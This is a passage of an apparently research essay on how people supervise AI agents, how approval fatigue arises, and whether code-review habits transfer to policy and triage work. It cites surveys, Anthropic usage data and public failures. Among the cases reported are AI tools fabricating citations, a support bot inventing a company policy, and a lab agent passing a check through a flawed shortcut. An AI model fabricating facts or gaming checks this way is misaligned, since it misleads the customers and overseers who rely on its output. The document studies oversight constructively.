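Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a different part of a reviewer's job, supervising an agent while it works. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

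Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people oversee the agent. Beginners approve every step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when that is necessary.

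If this is right, reviewers can approve less often and still supervise well. The habit would even be useful elsewhere, since reviewers would be saving their attention for the moments that need it. But the two trends could also appear without any improvement in judgement.

Part of the rise in interruptions comes from users letting the agent run freely more often, because someone who approves each step has already had a chance to say no and has less need to interrupt. If users interrupted 21% of turns when the agent runs freely and 1% when it asks permission, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9% as free running grew from 20% to 40% of the work, even if nobody watched more closely. A gap that wide seems unrealistic, so the change in settings probably explains only some of the rise. Separate interruption rates for the two settings would show how much.

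Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their mind about the task. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Only people who like the tool reach 750 sessions, so these users may have trusted it more from the start.

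Anthropic would need to know which turns were going wrong to find out whether experienced users are more selective. Suppose 10 turns in 100 contain a serious mistake, and a beginner interrupts 5 turns and catches 2 of the mistakes. An experienced user who interrupts 9 turns has become much better at catching mistakes if they catch 7, but more impatient if they catch 1. The published figures would show a rise from 5% to 9% in either case. Planting errors, or later checking a random sample of turns, could show which change had happened.

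Some evidence suggests that the extra freedom was justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the success rate isn't an independent measure.

Users who let a coding agent run without asking permission may not have been reviewing its requests carefully before, in which case they lose little oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove fatigue, since careful users would also accept nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. But it does mean that users get much more practice at approving requests than at refusing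 them.

Reviewers can step in when something goes wrong only if they can see that it has. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. It expects the shift towards letting agents run freely to be slower, or to look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. An agent drafting a shop's refund policy produces no error message, so a reviewer who has learned when to interrupt would have little to react to. Some mistakes outside code are also harder to undo. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

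### Whether tests replace discussion

The shift in habits may have begun before coding agents existed, when projects first adopted automated testing. *The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that started to use Travis-CI, a service that automatically builds and tests every proposed change. People discussed pull requests less after their projects adopted the service, even though it might have freed reviewers to discuss harder questions, such as whether the design was sound.

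Discussion fell, but code authors did not revise their changes correspondingly less. Cassee and colleagues conclude that developers did the same amount of work with less discussion. A plausible reason is that a failing test can replace a comment such as "this breaks on an empty list". In that case, the tests replaced a routine part of the reviewer's job, and reviewers did not use the time saved to comment more on other parts of the change.

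A reviewer can read code closely without commenting, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean less scrutiny. The scripts that Cassee and colleagues published as *code_reviews* also select only projects with more than 1,000 general comments on pull requests, so the result describes busy projects, where many of the earlier comments may have been unnecessary.

*Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, a study of 578,000 automated builds, found that a pull request was more likely to attract new reviewers when its build had passed. If people wait for a pass before they start reading, tests influence what they review as well as replacing some of their checking. These reviewers would get little practice at judging work without test results.

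Both studies measured whole projects that tested human-written code, so neither shows how any one reviewer's skill changed. They do make it less likely that the habits in the newer records are purely a response to AI. Records of clicks and comments can't show what a reviewer was looking for, so what developers say they check is a separate question.

### The same tool, used for documents

Some of the people in these records are probably already using coding agents for work without tests. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026. The shop's reviewer makes a similar switch after lunch, using the same agent in the same window.

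Usage records reveal little about the move from testable code to tasks without ground truth because of how Anthropic measured success. It counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project or the user's explicit confirmation. A document has no tests to pass, so the evidence will often be that the user was satisfied. If a reviewer approves a bad refund policy and thanks the agent, the session could count as a verified success. Anthropic says it can't observe what happened in the real world afterwards.

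None of these records follows the same reviewer from code into work without tests. The GitHub and company data contain only code, and Anthropic's figures on approval and interruption combine all uses of the tool, mostly software work. Anthropic's logs could show whether people with hundreds of coding sessions let the agent run freely in their first writing sessions more often than people who began with writing. To learn whether that was a mistake, someone would still have to read the documents and decide which were bad.

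## Surveys and interviews with developers who supervise agents

In surveys and interviews, researchers can ask developers what they look at before they approve a change and why they think it is safe. One recent survey comes close to testing whether oversight habits transfer within a single job, because the same developers reported how carefully they check two things.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

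When a coding agent repairs a checkout page, it produces a diff, a line-by-line display of what it changed. It may also ask permission to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service. Some of these actions never appear in the diff. For example, a command can delete a customer database even though the finished code looks correct.

The reviewer is responsible for both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes. Because the agent and the project are the same, these two jobs are much more alike than reviewing code and reviewing a refund policy. The main difference is that an action, unlike code, often leaves nothing to inspect. If reading code closely made people careful in general, close readers should also examine an action closely before approving it.

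For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They received 583 submissions and rejected nearly two-thirds. Most of the rejected submissions came from people recruited through LinkedIn and referrals who finished in under 13 minutes, when pilot testers had typically needed 24. Others failed attention checks, duplicated earlier submissions or identified themselves as bots. The remaining developers had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily.

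The survey asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading passwords and other secrets, and connecting to outside services.

| Developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
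| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Knew of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

Careful code reviewers were only 6 percentage points less likely to approve actions freely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The counts are compatible with anything from 19 points less likely to 7 points more likely, so a moderate benefit could still exist. Wu and colleagues also found no reliable link between general code-review habits and any of the seven types of action when each type was considered separately.

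The measure is coarse. A developer who reads every deletion command but approves web searches without checking them counts as freely approving "at least one type", even though this approach may be sensible. Careful code reviewers may also feel they can let the agent run because they will read everything at the end. That review can catch mistakes in the code, but it can't restore a deleted database.

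Even so, the result fits the spacecraft experiments, in which students who checked diagnoses thoroughly were not detectably more watchful while the alarm was silent. If careful code review doesn't reliably extend to the same agent's commands, the online shop can't assume it will extend to customer emails.

### Developers who read the diff

Some practices did go with more careful approval. The 56% of developers who inspected diffs were less likely to freely approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The differences were moderate. In random pairs of one developer who inspected diffs and one who did not, the non-inspector would be the freer approver about 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the inspector.

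Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. But a diff is little help in judging whether an agent should read a password file, so inspecting diffs may simply be something careful people do. The wording of the questions may matter too. Developers may answer "I inspect diffs" more accurately than "I review most code carefully" because it describes a specific action rather than a judgement about themselves.

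Some of these links could also be due to chance. Only six of the 76 combinations of practice and action were statistically significant, and one of the six was in the unexpected direction: developers who consulted documentation were more likely to let agents read secrets without close review.

Thirty-eight percent of the developers relied on automated tests to review agents' code, while 63 percent compared the output with the requirements. Reviewers could do the same with a refund policy by checking the draft against what the shop asked for, but they would still need to judge whether the shop had asked for the right things.

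### A personal style that might travel

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half gave high autonomy (4 or 5) for testing and for documentation, compared with 34% for planning and 39% for security and compliance. Documentation usually has no test suite, so developers don't seem to reserve high autonomy for work that tests can check.

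Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. One possible explanation is that each developer has a personal style of supervision. If so, the shop's reviewer might give her agent about as much freedom with emails as with code, regardless of the risks.

Such a style would also be limited, judging by these figures. After allowing for the average rating of each activity, the correlation between one developer's ratings of any two activities is about 0.28 (27.6 divided by 27.6 + 70.3). A developer who rates testing one point higher than another developer does would be expected to rate planning only about 0.3 points higher. The 70.3% of the variation includes both random error and developers' own views about where agents can be trusted.

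The apparent style may exist partly because some people choose high numbers on any scale. Many agents also apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, so a developer might give testing and planning equal freedom because the software makes it awkward to do otherwise. All 11 activities belong to software development, so the survey can't show whether a style would carry over to consumer law.

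Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with other forms of oversight. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave more autonomy in an activity also more often approved a type of action without close review. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards, such as restricting an agent's access.

### Knowing about incidents

In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of an incident or concerning practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of such approval were still 2.8 times as high in the first group (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8).

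Developers who approve freely may run into more trouble as a result, so it doesn't follow that learning about incidents makes people careless. The adjustment also leaves out how many requests each developer receives in a day, and someone who receives hundreds may approve more of them unread and see more of them go wrong. Or developers who know the risks may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each request, which would match the pattern in Anthropic's usage records. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations.

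Still, knowing about incidents doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful, just as warnings weren't enough in the spacecraft experiments. The shop would be unwise to rely on sending its reviewer news stories about agents' mistakes.

### How developers judge a request

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what developers consider when an agent requests permission. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 more to see whether the same patterns were common. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

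Practitioners judged a request mostly by how much access it would give the agent, how much harm could result and whether it fitted the task. Familiarity and the agent's environment also mattered. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. But 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action.

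These are sensible questions about commands, but they could mislead someone who reviews customer emails. Moving the report of an overheating kettle to general enquiries is a small action that fits the task and takes one click to reverse. It hardly needs checking by a developer's usual standards. But the move is dangerous because of what the email reports, and because nobody will reverse it unless somebody notices it.

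Many practitioners also apply their standards only some of the time. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped paying attention because the requests were so similar, and another said they approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

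How careful people say they are also depends on the question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial or no understanding. The survey respondents and interviewees were different people, so that comparison is rough.

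Studies of observed behaviour give another reason to treat survey answers with caution. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how reviewers said they would treat AI-written code and how they did. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Survey percentages are therefore better for comparing practices than for measuring how much checking takes place, which they probably overstate.

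### What replaces understanding

Interviews can reveal reasoning that a rating scale would miss. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers described how they supervised coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers identified four forms of oversight:

- Control in advance: setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it must never delete.
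- Planning together: agreeing on a design and breaking the task into small pieces.
- Monitoring in real time: watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary. Developers rarely did this, probably because they mostly gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less. Agents now work for much longer, so this may have changed.
- Review afterwards: checking the result. Developers talked about this most.

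Controlling an agent in advance and planning with it don't require a test suite. The shop's reviewer could give her agent the relevant law and agree on an outline before it drafts any refund terms. But planning also relied on tests to some extent, since one developer tried to divide tasks into pieces that could be tested separately. A refund policy is harder to divide this way, because a deadline that is fair on its own can become unfair when another clause makes the customer pay for postage.

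Developers found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. To cope, they took four shortcuts. The last column of this table is a guess at what form each shortcut might take when the work under review is a refund policy.

| Shortcut | Example from the interviews | Possible form on a refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the plan instead of the work | Looking at the plan and the end result, but not the steps between | Approving the outline and skimming the clauses |
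| Treat passing tests as proof | Reading test results because that is easier than reading code | None, as there are no tests |
| Skim for anything odd | Glancing at the names and inputs of functions | Glancing at headings and deadlines |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Releasing a feature in a programming language learned that month | Accepting clauses on consumer law |

Passing tests let developers accept code without fully understanding it. Several knew this was only as safe as the tests. One thought developers could ignore the code altogether if the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted and humans took full responsibility for the tests.

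If the reviewer were checking a refund policy, she would lose the only shortcut that involves running the work to see what happens. She could still use the other three, which all depend heavily on whether the draft looks right to her. Habits from code could plausibly do harm this way, though Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't study anyone doing other kinds of work.

Even in software, a developer may approve work he can't fully judge. The developer who released the feature in Go, a language unfamiliar to him, had read every line and thought it looked legitimate, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." He could at least run the program to check it, but a refund policy can't be checked that way.

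Some developers were more careful when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations whose design didn't matter. A reviewer who works this way could do the same with policy, if she realised how much harm a bad policy could do.

Seventeen interviews, mostly from one company, can show that these shortcuts exist but not how common they are. Wu's survey suggests that reliance on tests is far from universal. However, half of its respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

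### Confidence among other knowledge workers

None of these studies asked developers about work outside software. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in a much wider range of jobs, including a nurse, a lawyer, a commodities trader and some programmers. All of them used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them.

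For each task, participants rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how each rating was related to the odds that the participant reported critical thinking:

| Rating | Coefficient | Change in odds per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the AI can do the task | −0.69 | Down 50% |
| Confidence in doing it oneself without AI | 0.26 | Up 30% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | 0.31 | Up 36% |

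Participants' general trust in generative AI had no significant relationship with critical thinking once the statistical model included these ratings. This may help explain why Pyae found no link between trusting a chatbot and double-checking it. How much people check may depend on how well they expect the AI to do the task at hand, rather than on how much they trust AI overall.

The figures suggest that a reviewer could be less careful with policy than with code without trusting her agent more. Suppose she has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a piece of code. When she reviews the refund policy, she is just as confident in the agent, but two points less confident in both her ability to do the work herself and her ability to evaluate the result. Under the model, her chance of thinking critically would fall to about 32%, or to about 19% if she were also one point more confident in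 the agent.

That calculation treats correlations as effects, which Lee and colleagues say their analysis can't establish. Confidence might change how people think, but people who think hard about a task might also find more of the AI's mistakes and lose confidence in it. Participants also sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically. Self-confidence isn't the same as skill, as the overconfident programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study showed.

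People who generally reflected on their work were also more likely to report critical thinking when they used AI. This is some support for the idea that some people are careful across many kinds of task, although the same people supplied both answers. It doesn't show whether programming makes people careful in this way.

When describing how they judged quality, 125 participants mentioned objective criteria, such as whether a program ran without errors, and 77 mentioned subjective standards, such as whether advice for a social care service would work in real life. This split resembles the difference between code and policy. Objective checks may just be easier to describe, so the difference in counts doesn't mean that people check less when there is no clear standard. Another 58 participants said they had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject.

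*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), a later survey of 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye, found a different role for confidence. Neither students' opinion of their own thinking ability nor their confidence in working with AI directly predicted whether they reported critical thinking. Both were related to how much practical experience students had with AI. That experience was related to critical thinking only through two kinds of behaviour: dividing and coordinating work with the AI, and actively reworking its output.

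The two surveys don't flatly contradict each other, because confidence in working with an AI differs from confidence that it will get a particular task right, and students' coursework differs from paid work. Akgun and Toker also measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question, and someone who reworks an AI's answer has almost certainly evaluated it first. If Akgun and Toker are right, though, what the reviewer does with a draft matters more than how confident she feels. Rewriting the clause on lost parcels in her own words might make her notice a gap she would miss by reading it, if she knows enough about refunds to recognise one.

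## Evidence from policy drafting, customer triage and similar work

Organisations use AI to draft policies and answer customers, and a few of their failures are public in enough detail to show who checked the work and who found the mistake. These cases show which mistakes people miss when they have no tests to run, and controlled studies of similar work give some idea of how often they miss them. The public cases can't show whether experience with code helped or hurt, because nobody has reported what the reviewers had worked on before.

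### Invented books in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system through which the government penalises people on benefits who miss their obligations. The report cost about $290,000, according to Fortune (2025). Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released give a fairly exact timeline:

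- 4 July 2025: Deloitte's final report carries this date. It cites two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist.
- 22 August, seven weeks later: a journalist sends the department a list of errors that a welfare academic has noticed. The department asks Deloitte for an answer the same day.
- 2 September: Deloitte tells the finance department that its staff used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete citations, and that this probably contributed to the errors.
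- 8 September: the employment department asks for the final instalment of A$97,587 back. It complains that Deloitte never told it that AI was the cause.
- 26 September: Deloitte sends corrected versions after a review under its chief risk officer, and says that its findings and recommendations stand.

Most of the known errors take minutes to check. In another letter, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations points out that Deloitte cited one court case three times under the number of an unrelated migration case. A search for that number would have exposed the mistake.

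One alleged error is harder to catch. The report cited an article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about designing the computer system in modules. According to the journalist's enquiry, the real article argues against excessive conditions on benefits. A reviewer who only checked that the source existed would have found a real article by Carney in the cited journal issue, and might have corrected the title without checking whether the article supported the point.

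The department had considered and approved using AI to analyse computer code in this project. It had not discussed using AI to format citations, and Deloitte admitted that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. So the use of AI on code got more scrutiny than its use on text, perhaps because people think of citations as clerical work. But the letters don't show that the same staff did both tasks, and the lack of reported errors in the code analysis proves little, since outsiders could check the footnotes much more easily than the code analysis.

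### A national policy withdrawn after sixteen days

South Africa's government published a cabinet-approved draft national policy on AI for comment on 10 April 2026. On 24 April, an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. News24 reported the next day that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious, and Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes his view that the most likely explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified.

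Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that, a month later, the department told parliament two suspended officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without saying so. The department also suspected a Chilean document that officials had translated and used as background, but it hadn't finished investigating. Its own checks had flagged nothing before the press report. The title of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from the minister's later admission.

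The draft had passed internal review and received cabinet approval, but the drafters, reviewers and cabinet may each have assumed that another group had looked up the references. Several approvals therefore don't necessarily mean that anybody checked. According to TechCentral, another South African department had suspended staff less than a week earlier over fabricated references in a document that cabinet had approved.

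Checking all 67 references at five minutes each would have taken less than six hours. Checking just 20 at random would have given an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six known fakes. Instead, the policy is being redrafted, and the public won't see the new version before March 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

### A support bot that made up a rule

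In 2025, customers of Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. Some asked customer support, and a bot called "Sam" replied by email that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. No such policy existed, according to Fortune. Customers complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. The company's co-founder Michael Truell corrected the answer within days.

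Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Truell's explanation that AI gave the first response to support emails. A bug affecting slow connections appears to have caused the logouts. The bot attributed them to a usage policy that didn't exist, so customers who believed it had no reason to report the bug.

Cursor's customers include many people who supervise coding agents, and at first some of them took the reply as official. They didn't know an agent had written it, so this wasn't a failure to review an agent's work. Cursor's own staff would have recognised the invented policy immediately, but apparently none of them read the reply before it went out.

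| | Deloitte's report | South Africa's draft policy | Cursor's support email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved it | Deloitte, then the department | Officials, then the cabinet | Apparently nobody |
| What got through | Invented books and a false court quotation | At least six invented references | An invented policy |
| Who exposed it | A welfare academic and the press | An outside organisation and the press | Customers |
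| How long it took | Seven weeks from the report's date | About two weeks from publication | Days |
| What a check required | Looking up the source | Looking up the source | Asking the company |

### Mistakes that nobody can look up

In all three cases, the scandal came from errors that someone could have checked against the facts. These errors are closer in testability to the refund policy's legal deadline than to its fairness. AI drafts may also contain many errors of judgment, but those rarely become public cases because no single fact proves them.

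As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 policy documents contain a false citation and 30 contain a seriously bad judgment. Outsiders expose half of the false citations but can prove only one in 50 of the bad judgments. On average, the public record will then contain five false citations and 0.6 bad judgments. Almost 90% of the known failures will be false citations, although bad judgments are three times as common.

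A fake reference also points to AI in a way that an unfair clause doesn't, since people write unfair clauses too. Someone must also have a reason to look for the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that one public database listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026. The number is probably so high because opposing lawyers gain by checking every citation. No opposing lawyer has a reason to check a refund policy until a customer sues.

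Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports Malatsi's comment that much of the draft policy's content had not faced significant challenge. The content may have been sound, but the lack of challenge is weak evidence of that, because critics had only 16 days of a planned two-month comment period and the references were much easier to attack. Deloitte's statement that its findings were unaffected is weak for a similar reason, since correcting the footnotes can't establish whether the recommendations were good.

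### Experts and a flawed assistant

Controlled studies can avoid this bias by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with work that is partly a matter of opinion. Twelve university-educated people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, pacing and whether the vocabulary suited the intended pupil. They first rated each video alone, then saw an AI's score and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their ratings.

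The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower on a five-point scale. They told the experts to verify the AI's work because it could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

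Those figures imply a d′ of about 1.1, so the experts could tell bad scores from good ones to some extent. They objected only when the evidence favoured an error by at least about 2.2 to 1. If a miss is as bad as a needless objection, this threshold suits work that is wrong 31% of the time, close to the 28% of scores the researchers had altered. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold suits work that is wrong only 8% of the time, and the experts objected far too rarely. The 44% could therefore reflect a sensible balance or serious leniency, depending on how much harm a bad rating does.

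The experts changed their own ratings on 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct scores. Dong and colleagues interpret this to mean that people often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the experts had already rated the videos themselves, so leaving a rating alone was often the right response to a false score. Only 17% of the changes on planted errors, or about 11 of 312 ratings, moved towards the false score. Rating the videos before seeing the AI's scores may have protected the experts, but the study had no group that saw the AI's scores first to compare them with.

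Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to refund policies. A single researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided which scores were right. The team also dropped planted errors when the experts had no clear consensus or when spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The 44% therefore applies to errors that a careful viewer could verify. Nobody knows the rate for clauses on which experts disagree.

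### When the customer is the reviewer

Cursor's customers were the only people who read the replies from its assistant, Sam, and many organisations now rely on customers to notice an assistant's mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies that bear on whether people do notice them. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person can do any of these without the others. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured scepticism or checking directly.

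General warnings did little. In one trial, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Citing sources worked better, probably because sources make an answer easier to check. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In another experiment, with 400 people, disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they mostly made people warier of all advice and generally didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

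Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail looks more promising. In one study, this helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. A company would first have to find out which kinds of message its email agent misfiles, such as safety reports that read like ordinary questions, and could then give its reviewer a list of them.

Blanchard and colleagues also found that none of the studies varied the kind of content to test whether people check some kinds more carefully than others. That comparison matters for people who work on both code and policy.

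There is even less research on triage. No published study seems to report how many of an AI's misfiled support tickets human reviewers catch. In the closest study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, 1,298 members of the public decided what might be wrong in invented medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from a language model, while a control group used their ordinary resources. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

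A person in the loop therefore doesn't always improve a triage decision. However, the participants with a model had to describe the symptoms and interpret its replies, whereas the shop's reviewer sees both the email and the queue the agent chose, and she handles similar emails every day. The result is still a reason to measure her performance rather than assume that her presence helps.

### The person or the role

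*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, attributes such failures less to the reviewer's habits than to the job she has been given. Passi and Singh argue that a person can step in effectively only if she knows enough about the agent, has a usable view of what it does and has real control over it. Companies often provide a pause button or an approval prompt without the rest. When something goes wrong, the user takes the blame for a failure that others made likely.

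The South African case fits this argument fairly well. The department suspended two officials, and members of parliament asked how two people could be to blame for a failure that had gone uncaught through so many stages. Malatsi agreed that there was "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

The report's main evidence comes from a laboratory that tests AI agents on biological research. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The scientists noticed the error only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

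This happened on a task with an answer key. Without one, a reviewer of policy drafts has even more reason to look at the agent's method, but following its steps can take more time than the task justifies. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 7,230 words to answer one geography question.

If the problem is the tools and time a reviewer is given, she could do well on code and badly on policy without having learned anything harmful, even if all her good habits carried over. For policy, she may have only a draft, an approve button and ten minutes, without the tests, line-by-line view of changes and easy way to undo them that she has for code.

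Passi and Singh don't measure how much a better role improves the work, and their examples come from one laboratory. People in the same role also perform differently. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more silent errors than beginners with the same tools and instructions. A company that gives its reviewer more time and authority still needs someone who knows consumer law.

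### Relations that must hold

The laboratory also had a good way to check work without knowing the right answer. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate. Before trusting an agent's leg analysis, the lead researcher plotted the movements of both legs and looked for that pattern. If it was missing, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong.

Programmers already test software this way when they don't know the correct output but know how two outputs should relate. The shop's reviewer could reword an email and see whether the agent still sends it to the same queue. She could also invent two customers who differ only in the value of their parcels and check whether the draft policy treats them differently without a reason. This is probably one of the most useful things testing experience could contribute to policy work.

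A draft can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. In the same laboratory, an agent could shift every label by one video frame because two programming languages start counting from different numbers. The legs would still alternate and the plot would look plausible. Similarly, a policy can be consistent across all customers but unfair to them.

### Planted errors

Airports have long used planted errors to train and measure baggage screeners. The X-ray system inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught it. Screeners almost never get this outcome feedback from real bags, because real weapons are so rare.

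People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers in a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. In experiments published in 2007, they found that rarity shifted the volunteers' threshold for reporting a target without changing their ability to see one. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped.

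That result is encouraging for reviewers who lose their feedback, because the practice carried over to a period without any. But the volunteers were still searching the same kind of image, which suggests that the shop should run its practice sessions on emails and policy clauses rather than rely on the feedback its reviewer gets from code.

Planted errors also reveal how much she misses. If the shop misfiles ten emails on purpose and she catches six, she probably catches about 60% of similar mistakes. If she also finds three of the agent's real mistakes, there were probably about 3/0.6 = 5 in total:

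estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Planting known errors shows how much a reviewer misses, so a reviewer who misses most flaws is less likely to conclude that there are few. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the reviewer catches six of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and the number of real errors anywhere from 3 to 11. Allowing for luck in finding the real errors would widen that second range.

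A larger sample won't help if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose the agent made ten subtle mistakes and the reviewer found three. If she caught 90% of the planted errors because they were obvious, the formula would give an estimate of three or four real mistakes instead of ten, and the shop would be falsely reassured.

The reviewer may also learn to catch only the kinds of errors the shop plants. The students with the spacecraft aid got better at checking the function that had failed in training, but not the other one. False deadlines and contradictory clauses are the easiest errors to plant, so a reviewer who trains on them may become very good at finding them and take her score as proof that she can judge a policy. Drawing the planted errors from real complaints and changing them often would reduce this risk. The shop must also return every misfiled email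 to the right queue, or its test could delay a real safety report.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict

A second person may notice errors the first one missed. If two of the EduPanel experts made their mistakes independently, at least one would object to 1 − 0.56² = 69% of the planted errors, compared with 44% for one expert. Needless objections would also rise from 10% to 19%.

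Much of that gain doesn't require a second person. One expert with the same sensitivity would catch about 60% of the planted errors if she objected more readily, so that she also objected to 19% of the correct scores. Even in the best case, then, the second expert adds about nine percentage points, and the lower threshold for objecting accounts for the other sixteen.

Unlike a lower threshold, two separate reviews make it possible to estimate how many flaws both reviewers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by counting how many fish from one catch turn up again in a second. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain.

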